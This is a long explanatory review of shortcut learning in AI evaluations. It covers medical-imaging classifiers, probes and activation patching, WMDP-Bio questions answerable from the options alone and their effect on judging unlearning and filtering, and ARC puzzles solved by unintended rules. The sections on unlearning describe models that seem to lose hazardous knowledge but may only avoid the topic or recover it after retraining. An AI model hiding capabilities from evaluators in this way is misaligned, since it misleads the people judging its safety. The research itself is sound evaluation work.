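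Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image borders, the shoulders and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters affected the network's predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 in the positive one. The researchers then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size to see whether any patch would have a similar effect. Only four raised the odds by more than the letters had, and none lowered them by more.

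Testing a model on X-rays from another hospital is a good way to catch shortcuts that work only at the first hospital, but it can miss shortcuts that work at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks at both sites could recognise a patient's sex and whether the beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If either is related to the diagnosis at both hospitals, a detector that uses it will pass the test. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

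Splitting the test images by a suspected cue can reveal a shortcut even when the cue appears in data from every source. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study of a classifier for collapsed lungs. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.94 on images with a chest drain and 0.77 on images without. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the classifier performed worse on the group that included untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

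Researchers can also check which shortcuts are available in the data before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast helped separate positive from negative cases in one public COVID-19 collection, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A copyright tag is easy to recognise as a shortcut once a map highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps would alert an engineer who wasn't looking for a particular mark. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital's initials, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

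They then measured whether each model had learned the shortcut. They took clean images that the model had placed in other classes, added the mark, and counted how many switched to the class paired with that mark. They labeled the model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every mark and class. They therefore knew in advance which of these models used a shortcut.

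The table shows how similar the maps were for hand X-rays with the planted initials. A score of 1 means two maps are identical, and two unrelated photographs score close to 0. The first two rows compare a model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the initials.

| Comparison | Three common map methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, marked X-rays, against the ideal map | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
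| Normal model, marked X-rays, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model against normal model, clean X-rays | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

Maps of the spurious model highlighted the initials when they were present, but so did maps of the normal model, which did not depend on them. An engineer relying on the maps could easily raise a false alarm. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no obvious outline for a map to highlight.

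The last row covers an engineer who has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. The guided backpropagation results support this conclusion, since the maps looked much the same for both models. The other three methods gave rather different maps, which could in principle be a warning, but an engineer with one suspect model has no normal model to compare it with, and two normal models might also produce different maps.

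The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among participants who did not know about the possible shortcuts, the median rating of a spurious model was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations may have made these participants slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median rating of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and used a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user chooses.

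A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is a little more encouraging. Its model learned that a white square in the top left corner meant "automobile". On pictures without the square, a gradient map still peaked in that corner 56% of the time, and Grad-CAM, which makes coarser maps from a late layer of the network, did so 92% of the time. A map that keeps highlighting an empty corner should raise suspicion. But a mark that always appears in the same place is an easy case, and the textbook still says that maps help only "if you know to check".

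Some newer methods name recurring patterns so that people don't have to spot them. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned to rely on four. The method clearly identified three of the four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on classifiers without a shortcut. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a shortcut that nobody had planted. When a model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the concepts it used most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Like a chest drain, these are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

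### Models trained without labels

In the horse and COVID-19 cases, the shortcut helped the models predict the labels in their training data. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found shortcuts in models trained without such labels (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; final version 2025). Developers often build many other models on these, so one flaw can spread widely.

One was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of it, again with X-rays from mixed sources. The classifier's overall accuracy was 89%, averaged over positive and negative cases. But on the more varied of the two sources, it misclassified 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays as positive, or about 10 of 25, which is too small a sample to give an exact rate.

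To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It scores pairs of regions, one from each image, by how much they contribute to the similarity. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from writing that appeared on both. Ordinary CLIP relied in the same way on logos on photographs of garbage trucks. When the researchers added a logo to every photograph in a test of eight types of truck, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of two other models trained without labels barely fell. They suggest that CLIP uses writing because it often helps to match an image with its caption.

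They also found a cue that a person would not notice. An inspection system flagged defective products by comparing their photographs with photographs of flawless ones. Pixel maps highlighted both the defects and normal parts of the background. The maps alone could not explain the background's contribution, but by dividing the credit between coarse and fine detail, the researchers traced it to very fine detail. When they resized the photographs with better software, which smooths such detail, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

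### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Researchers run the model on many examples, record the activity at some layer as a list of numbers, and give each example a label. A linear probe then learns a weight for each number:

probability of the label = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights, and w · h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe can predict the labels of new examples, the activity contains information about those labels.

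*Mirage Probes* applied this method to vision-language models, which sometimes describe images that nobody sent. Its authors wanted to know whether a model might also ignore an image that it did receive. They asked every question with and without the image and labelled the reply to the image by comparing the two:

- "Mirage-like" meant that both replies gave the same answer in very similar words.
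- "Non-mirage-like" meant that, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said that it could not answer.
- They left out ambiguous cases, such as a model that confidently described a missing image but changed its answer when it received the real one.

A probe could learn to predict these labels from the topic or phrasing. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. When some versions produced a mirage-like reply and others didn't, the researchers kept one of each as a matched pair, with the same image and almost the same question. They also trained a simple text classifier on the words in the replies. The table gives accuracy across three benchmarks combined, for a model with 2 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Guessing would score 50% on the matched pairs.

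| | Ovis2.5-2B, matched pairs | Qwen3-VL-32B, matched pairs | Ovis2.5-2B, all labelled replies | Qwen3-VL-32B, all labelled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 72% | 61% | 71% | 59% |
| Text classifier | 65% | 52% | 76% | 73% |
| Difference probe | 92% | 77% | 92% | 84% |

With matched pairs, the linear probe beat the text classifier by 7 to 9 points, so the activity probably contained information that the words did not. The evidence is modest because the text classifier recorded only which words and pairs of neighbouring words appeared, and a better one might close the gap. With all the labelled replies, the text classifier beat the linear probe.

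The difference probe takes as input the model's activity with the image minus its activity without it. Its results look much stronger, but it may be detecting whether the model said it couldn't answer in the run without the image, rather than how the model treated the image. The label depends partly on that response, and the probe's input includes activity from the same run.

The labels are also imperfect. A model might guess "pneumonia" without an X-ray, then examine the X-ray properly and give the same answer in similar words. The second answer would be labeled mirage-like even though the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* acknowledges that its labels are a rough guide and that its main result is a correlation.

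Even with perfect labels, a probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. The neural network in the horse study barely changed its answer when the copyright tag disappeared, but a probe could probably still have detected the tag in the network's early layers, which preserve a lot of detail from the picture.

### Changing the internal activity

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing the internal activity that carries it and checking whether the answer changes. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy on the truck photographs with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed about the same. So the text features had caused most or all of the accuracy lost to the logos. Removing an equal number of random features would be a useful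 comparison, like DeGrave and colleagues' random patches. The repair might also hurt performance on tasks where a model should read text, such as recognising road signs.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) added a probe's weights to the models' activity to strengthen or weaken a visual concept. In the examples it presents, the models' descriptions of the scene changed accordingly, which is evidence that the models used information about the concept.

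Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the usual steps. Suppose one picture shows a cup to the left of a plate and another shows it to the right. The researcher runs the model on the first picture and stores the activity of one component. They then run it on the second picture, but replace that component's activity with the stored version. If the answer moves from "right" towards "left", the component affects the answer. The size of the effect is:

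recovery = (patched − second) ÷ (first − second)

Each term is the model's score for "left" minus its score for "right". If this difference is 4 for the first picture, −2 for the second and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) studied three vision-language models whose middle layers contained readable information about the right answer. It used patching to replace the activity in those layers with activity from an example that had a different right answer. Far fewer than 5% of the models' answers changed, although patching one smaller component in one model had a detectable effect. This doesn't prove that the models never use the information. The paper suggests that later layers may read it only when other activity is in the right state, and patching one place leaves that other activity as it was.

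## Biology hazard questions answered from the options alone

When a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model, the model's score on a test of that knowledge should fall to chance, but it can stay high if the answer options contain shortcuts. This is a problem for WMDP-Bio, a widely used public test of knowledge related to biological weapons.

### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Questions about how to build a weapon could have helped someone build one, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms a small part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The final version has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including the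 1,273 biology questions that make up WMDP-Bio.

Researchers use WMDP-Bio to judge two ways of keeping a model from using hazardous biology knowledge. Filtering removes relevant documents from the training data before training, while unlearning changes a trained model so that it can no longer use what it learned from them. Researchers count either method as successful if the WMDP-Bio score falls while scores on unrelated tests stay the same. For example, *EvoMU* (2026) defines forgetting as the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning.

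Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They were more careful about high scores, because a model might know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. A high-scoring model might not know the facts either, if it used shortcuts to choose its answers.

### Guessing without the question

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to test unlearning only on questions that a small model, gemma-2b-it, knew the answers to. They asked the model each question with the options in all 24 possible orders and kept the 172 questions it always got right. This screened out luck and any preference for a particular letter. But when they removed the question and showed only the options, the model still got 39 of the 172 right in every order. They found that the longest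 option was correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct.

In a larger check, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Deep Ignorance*) gave only the answer options to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP came out. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, slightly more than in Farrell and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two teams measured length differently.

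All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone, or 31.81% of the test. O'Brien and colleagues call these shortcut questions and the remaining 868 the robust subset. Three models guessing at random would all be right on only about 20 questions, so luck explains few of the 405. Removing a question only when all three models answer it correctly discards far fewer good questions than B-Clean, which removes an image question if even one model answers it without the image.

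The robust subset may still contain questions that one or two of the models answered from clues. The published figures imply that the three models' options-only accuracy on the 868 questions was between 27% and 34%. That is close to chance partly because the researchers had removed 405 questions that these models got right.

### How to score 49% with no biology

Suppose a model gets all 405 shortcut questions right from clues in the options and guesses at random on the other 868. It will get about 217 of those right, so its score will be:

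(405 + 217) ÷ 1,273 = 49%

O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53%. Someone who saw only the two total scores would conclude that the models had about the same amount of knowledge, and would think the one that lacked it was dangerous.

Shortcuts can also make a successful filter look weak. If a second model gets the 405 right and answers 60% of the robust subset correctly, it scores 73% overall. If filtering removes all of its relevant knowledge but none of its skill at guessing, its score falls to 49%. The model keeps half of its above-chance performance, so the filter looks only half effective even though it removed all the relevant knowledge.

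### What filtering removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the training data. Their strong filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Their weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it kept some of the flagged documents, selected using a classifier.

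They also made a fill-in version of the test, known as a cloze test. The model sees the question without the options, and the researchers calculate how likely it would be to write each of the four possible answers:

answer score = log-probability of the answer ÷ length of the answer

The model's choice is the answer with the highest score after dividing by length, which stops long answers from losing just because they contain more words. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options. The fill-in scores for the filtered models come from EleutherAI's documentation page *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

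| | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Removing the shortcut questions lowers every score but barely changes how effective the strong filter looks. The strongly filtered model kept 54% of the unfiltered model's above-chance performance on the full test, 53% on the robust subset, and none on the fill-in version. The weakly filtered model kept about 16% on the fill-in version, too little to distinguish from chance with this many questions. EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, summarised the result as a fall to nearly random chance, which is true of the fill-in test but not of the multiple-choice test.

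One explanation for the difference is that the filtered models could still use clues in the robust subset. Another is that they had learned some biology that the fill-in test was too insensitive to detect. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36% on that test, so a partial loss would be hard to see. Some knowledge could well have survived the filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from the documents supplied with WMDP for unlearning, and *SHRED* (2026) argues that many WMDP questions depend on material outside those documents.

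There is also some evidence that clues contributed to the models' scores. When the researchers altered the filtered models' internal activity to push them towards correct answers, multiple-choice scores rose but fill-in scores did not. The researchers suspect that this taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology also often raised their scores, possibly because knowing the vocabulary helped them guess.

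O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that filtering had simply left the models unused to multiple-choice tests. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the robust scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by only about 2 points each.

### Clues or knowledge

Answering without seeing the question can require knowledge of the subject. If the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, someone who knows Australia may guess that the question asks for the capital and choose Canberra. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested whether models could make similar inferences by having them write a question to fit the options and then answer it.

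The filtering results suggest that biology knowledge helped with the 405 shortcut questions. Removing biology documents with the strong filter cut accuracy on these questions by 24 points, compared with 9 points on the robust subset. The drop should have been small if only length and phrasing gave the answers away. Discarding these questions therefore loses some evidence about what a model knows. But the strongly filtered model still got 49% of them right, so those clues probably helped too, unless the questions were easier.

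Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tried to separate the two explanations across 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, taking up to 1,000 questions from each:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see only the options, reason step by step and choose an answer.
2. Each model then guesses what the missing question was.
3. Another model judges whether the guess means the same as the real question.
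4. The question counts as having a shortcut if the models chose the right answer but did not recover the question. A majority vote settles disagreements between the three.

On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but only 6% counted as shortcuts under this rule. The shortcut rate was 12% for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 31% for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing the shortcut questions left the ranking of ten models unchanged. To check GPT-5's judgments, Balepur and colleagues compared them with human labels on 271 questions. The judgments matched the labels 82% of the time, whereas always answering "no shortcut" would have matched them 64% of the time.

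The drop from 83% to 6% probably exaggerates how much of the models' success was legitimate. The models chose an answer before guessing the question, so a model could pick the longest option, then work out a question to fit it. A model that had memorised the benchmark could also recover the question perfectly, and Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA online. The method can also make the opposite mistake, because a biologist might recognise the only true statement among four without knowing the exact question.

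WMDP was not one of the 12 benchmarks. Running this check on the 405 shortcut questions, with both filtered and unfiltered models, would give a better idea of how many to keep.

### Low scores from models that still know

A model may also score low on WMDP-Bio despite having the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues found that after one common unlearning method, gemma-2b-it answered "A" 62% of the time, up from 25%. A model that mostly picks one letter will score near chance whatever it knows.

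*Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth answer option to WMDP-Bio questions for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12% of the time, and two models, each trained with a different unlearning method, chose it 94% and 63% of the time. The paper treats the 94% result as a sign of effective unlearning, but the model may only have learned to avoid the topic.

Further training can sometimes reveal whether a model has lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous topics. With the stronger of two versions, their unfiltered model scored 27% on the robust subset, lower than either filtered model. But a little extra training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not rise. Comparing only the original scores would have made circuit breaking look like the better safeguard,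 even though it was more fragile.

Even a recovered score is hard to interpret. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that extra training restored an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio accuracy when the researchers scored the letter it chose, but not when they scored the text of the answers. The recovery may also come from guessing, for example by picking the longest option. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions after an attempt to reverse unlearning. The longest option was correct in about 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and in one of the other seven, though the sample is very small.

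### Free answers and contrast sets

The most direct remedy is to remove the options and ask the model to write its own answer. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends this format, which teachers call constructed response. It removes every clue in the options and is closer to how people use models, since someone seeking help with a weapon would not supply four possible answers. The fill-in version of WMDP-Bio is only a partial remedy, because the model still never has to produce an answer.

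Free-form answers are harder to grade because a correct answer may be worded differently from the reference answer. Some questions also can't be converted to a free-form format, such as those asking which of four options is best. On hazardous topics, a model may refuse to answer, which reveals little about what it knows. Researchers can sometimes test a version of the model without refusal training, but outside evaluators rarely have access to one.

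Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber also discuss deducting marks for wrong answers. This discourages blind guessing but does much less about shortcuts. With a penalty of a third of a mark per wrong answer, random guessing scores zero on average, but the model in the earlier example would still score 32% with no relevant knowledge.

A contrast set is made of minimal pairs, like the paired videos in TimeBlind. Here, the two questions in each pair have the same options but different correct answers. With the four Australian cities, one question could ask for the capital and the other for the city with the famous opera house. Random guessing gets both right about 6% of the time.

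Contrast sets are easy to grade automatically, so they are useful for checking progress while developing a filter or unlearning method. But experts have to write the extra questions, and a model may recognise an answer it could not have produced. Free-form answers are better evidence of how much a model could help an attacker, provided the evaluator can tell ignorance from refusal.

### Biological-risk tests in 2026

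Developers still use WMDP alongside newer tests. xAI's 2026 model card for Grok 4.6 includes it along with BioUseBench, practical multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test and a biosecurity version of it. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also includes WMDP. The Grok 4.6 card calls the test "WMDP dual-use knowledge (MCQ)", which doesn't indicate that xAI uses the robust subset.

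Screening for options-only shortcuts does not seem to be standard practice. The version of WMDP in Inspect Evals, a public library of tests hosted by the UK government, includes all 3,668 questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, an unlearning paper from November 2026, still measures success by plain accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Screening would take little work, because EleutherAI has released both a copy of WMDP-Bio with the likely shortcut questions labelled and the fill-in version.

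Other evaluations have no answer options to exploit. LatchBio tests models as agents on biological work and reports separately how often they refuse dangerous tasks and how often they complete routine ones. In its tests of Grok 4.6, published by xAI in September 2026, the model refused 59.2% of dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones. Reporting both makes it easier to see whether a model is cautious or merely incapable, though agents can find shortcuts of their own. Scale AI and its partners developed BioRiskEval, which uses extra training and probes to look for knowledge that filtering was supposed to keep out of models trained on biological data. They were able to recover some of it.

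The largest developers no longer rely mainly on low test scores to argue that their models are safe. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so they rely on safeguards against misuse. A score inflated by shortcuts matters less to a developer that already assumes its model may be dangerous.

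Accurate scores matter more for models that anyone can download and modify, because their developers can't monitor how people use them. Even for these models, a lack of knowledge offers limited protection. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so a search tool could supply much of what filtering had removed.

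## Abstract puzzles solved by unintended rules

Even without answer options to choose from, a model can reach the right answer by a rule the test's designers didn't intend. Researchers have studied this with ARC, a family of grid puzzles on which AI companies routinely report scores as a sign of general reasoning. In one study, models and people had to state the rule behind each answer, and judges assessed both the rules and the answers.

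### Puzzles that need very little knowledge

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from these demonstrations and apply it to a new test grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

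Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, without rewarding education. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) explains that the puzzles are meant to require only "core knowledge" that people are born with or pick up very early. This includes a sense of small quantities, basic geometry such as symmetry and containment, and the idea that the world contains separate objects.

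ARC solvers also have to draw the answer, so they can't find it by comparing candidate answers. That shortcut had already spoiled RAVEN, a large set of multiple-choice abstract reasoning puzzles modelled on an IQ test. Each puzzle had eight candidate answers, and RAVEN's makers had created the wrong ones by changing one attribute of the right one. A solver could therefore find the right answer by picking the most common shape, size and shade among the eight. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, recount that networks trained on the candidate answers alone scored over 90%.

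They then tested two networks that could not use this shortcut because they scored each candidate answer separately. The better one got 89% on ordinary RAVEN puzzles. On puzzles that presented two ideas from its training in new forms, it got 62% for sameness and 68% for progression. Even without the shortcut, the ordinary score was a poor predictor of how well the network would handle the same idea in a new form.

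### ConceptARC

A correct answer to one ARC puzzle about counting doesn't show that the solver can count, because some other strategy may work on that puzzle. Moskvichev and colleagues therefore built ConceptARC around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, and sameness. Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 30 tasks per concept and 480 in all. In one sameness puzzle the rule keeps only objects with the same shape, and in another it keeps only lines that run in the same direction. A solver that gets nearly all 30 tasks right probably grasps the concept well.

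The designers made the tasks easy for people. Averaged over the 16 concepts, people solved 91% of the tasks within three attempts in 2023, while the winning program from an earlier ARC competition solved 51% and GPT-4 solved 19%.

### Where ARC scores stand

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. As of November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and at least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

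Much smaller systems have improved quickly too. In the foundation's 2026 competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

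All of these scores count correct answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined which rules produced those answers. They gave the 480 ConceptARC tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for an output grid and a rule in words. The models received the puzzles either as images or in the usual text format, which replaces each colour with a number from 0 to 9. Sometimes the models could also write and run Python code.

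For people, the researchers used unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which participants saw images and explained their rule after solving a task. They sorted every rule into one of three groups, using the ConceptARC designers' own rules as a reference:

- A correct and intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept that the puzzle is about.
- A correct but unintended rule fits the demonstrations in some other way.
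- An incorrect rule does not fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top object and the bottom object. A human participant and Claude each wrote almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size.

A simplified version of the puzzle, with the colour numbers in brackets, shows how these rules come apart:

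| Position | Demonstration | Test grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | blue (1), 3 cells | yellow (4), 3 cells |
| Second | yellow (4), 3 cells | blue (1), 3 cells |
| Third | green (3), 5 cells | green (3), 5 cells |
| Bottom | red (2), 3 cells | red (2), 3 cells |

In the demonstration, blue and red disappear. The human rule predicts this because blue is at the top and red is at the bottom. Gemini's rule also predicts it, because blue, red and yellow tie for smallest, and blue and red have the lowest numbers. o3's rule is incorrect because it would also remove yellow.

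On the test grid, the human rule removes yellow and red, but Gemini's removes blue and red again. Its rule depends on the arbitrary encoding of blue as 1 and yellow as 4, which isn't visible in the picture. In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule fitted all the demonstrations, but its output grid was wrong.

Unintended rules often gave the right grid. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This happened to pick the middle colour in the demonstrations and in the test grid.

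### Right answers from other rules

The table shows results at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering. The three middle columns divide the correct grids but don't always add up to 100%, because the judges could not classify some rules. The last column gives the share of all 480 tasks for which the model gave an intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. Most of the figures in that column follow from the percentages in Beger and colleagues' appendix.

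| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Intended rule, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 68% | 22% | 9% | 54.6% |
| o3, text, with Python | 75.6% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini, text, with Python | 60.4% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 46.0% |
| Claude, text, with Python | 55.0% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 5.6% | 56% | 11% | 33% | 30.4% |
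| o3, images, with Python | 29.2% | 70% | 19% | 11% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, images, with Python | 5.8% | 79% | 4% | 18% | 23.5% |
| Claude, images, with Python | 6.9% | 58% | 6% | 33% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74% | 3% | 4% | unknown |

With text inputs, o3 got 77% of the grids right, more than people did on their first attempt, but it stated the intended rule on only 55% of the tasks. Using grid accuracy to measure the intended reasoning would therefore overestimate it by more than 20 points for o3 and by 14 points for Gemini.

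Claude is an exception to this pattern. It stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced a correct grid, because many of its wrong grids came with the intended rule. Some of those grids were wrong only in format, such as brackets around the rows. Accepting them would raise Claude's accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%, close to its share of intended rules. Its total score therefore roughly matched how often it stated the intended rule, even though about a fifth of its correct grids came with some other rule.

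Beger and colleagues report that about 27% of o3's correct grids with Python had an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for people. The comparison is less certain than it looks because 19% of the people's explanations were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the human figure to 9%. Counting them all as unintended or incorrect, which is surely too harsh, raises it to 26%.

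People also saw pictures, and might have used number patterns too if they had received rows of digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in AI were based on scores in the same text format, so those claims should be checked in that format.

### Scores that are too low

When o3 was given the puzzles as images and could not use Python, it stated the intended rule on 30% of tasks but produced the correct grid on only 6%. Its grid accuracy therefore greatly understated how often it had worked out the rule.

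Much of the models' difficulty came from misreading the picture, such as getting the size of the grid wrong or putting an object a cell or two out of place. Even when the models could use Python, these visual errors affected 49% of o3's tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 a lot, probably because o3 could measure the picture with image-processing code.

The gap between o3's performance with text and with images was also smaller when measured by its rules. Without Python, its accuracy was 71 points lower with images, but its rate of intended rules was only 24 points lower. That difference is still substantial, so misplaced cells don't explain the whole accuracy gap. The low accuracy with images understated o3's abstract reasoning, but it still matters to a person who needs a finished grid, since a model that understands the rule but can't draw the result is of little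 use to them.

The software around a model can also make its score too low. ARC-AGI-3 games take many moves, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running them. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the first and 98.6% in the second. GPT-6.2's score of 100% came from the second kind of set-up, and the model scored 70.3% in the standard one.

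OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after an earlier model scored badly. The Decoder reported Chollet's view that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but that software built for the benchmark is not. That seems a reasonable distinction when the claim is about what customers can get from a model. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms, but its scores shouldn't be treated as estimates of the most a model can do.

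### Whether the stated rule was the one used

A model could solve a puzzle using one rule and describe a different one, as people sometimes do, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the model's output grid. For puzzles presented as text, the two matched in 98% of cases for o3, 94% for Gemini and 92% for Claude. The figures for images were similar once the judges had allowed for visual errors.

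If a model produces exactly the wrong grid that its odd rule predicts, it probably used that rule or something very like it. A match is much weaker evidence when the grid is right, because the intended and unintended rules then predict the same grid. A model might have noticed the top and bottom objects and still written down a rule about sizes and numbers. Between 6% and 9% of the correct grids with text also came with a rule that didn't fit the demonstrations, so either the model was lucky or the rule poorly described what it had done.

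The rules also varied between attempts. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 tasks, and the judges put all three of a model's rules in the same group on only 54% to 56% of the tasks. The overall shares were stable, so they are more reliable than a judgment about how a model solves any one puzzle.

A test that doesn't rely on stated rules is to change the feature that a suspected shortcut uses. Beger and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". The puzzles stayed the same, but accuracy fell:

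| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
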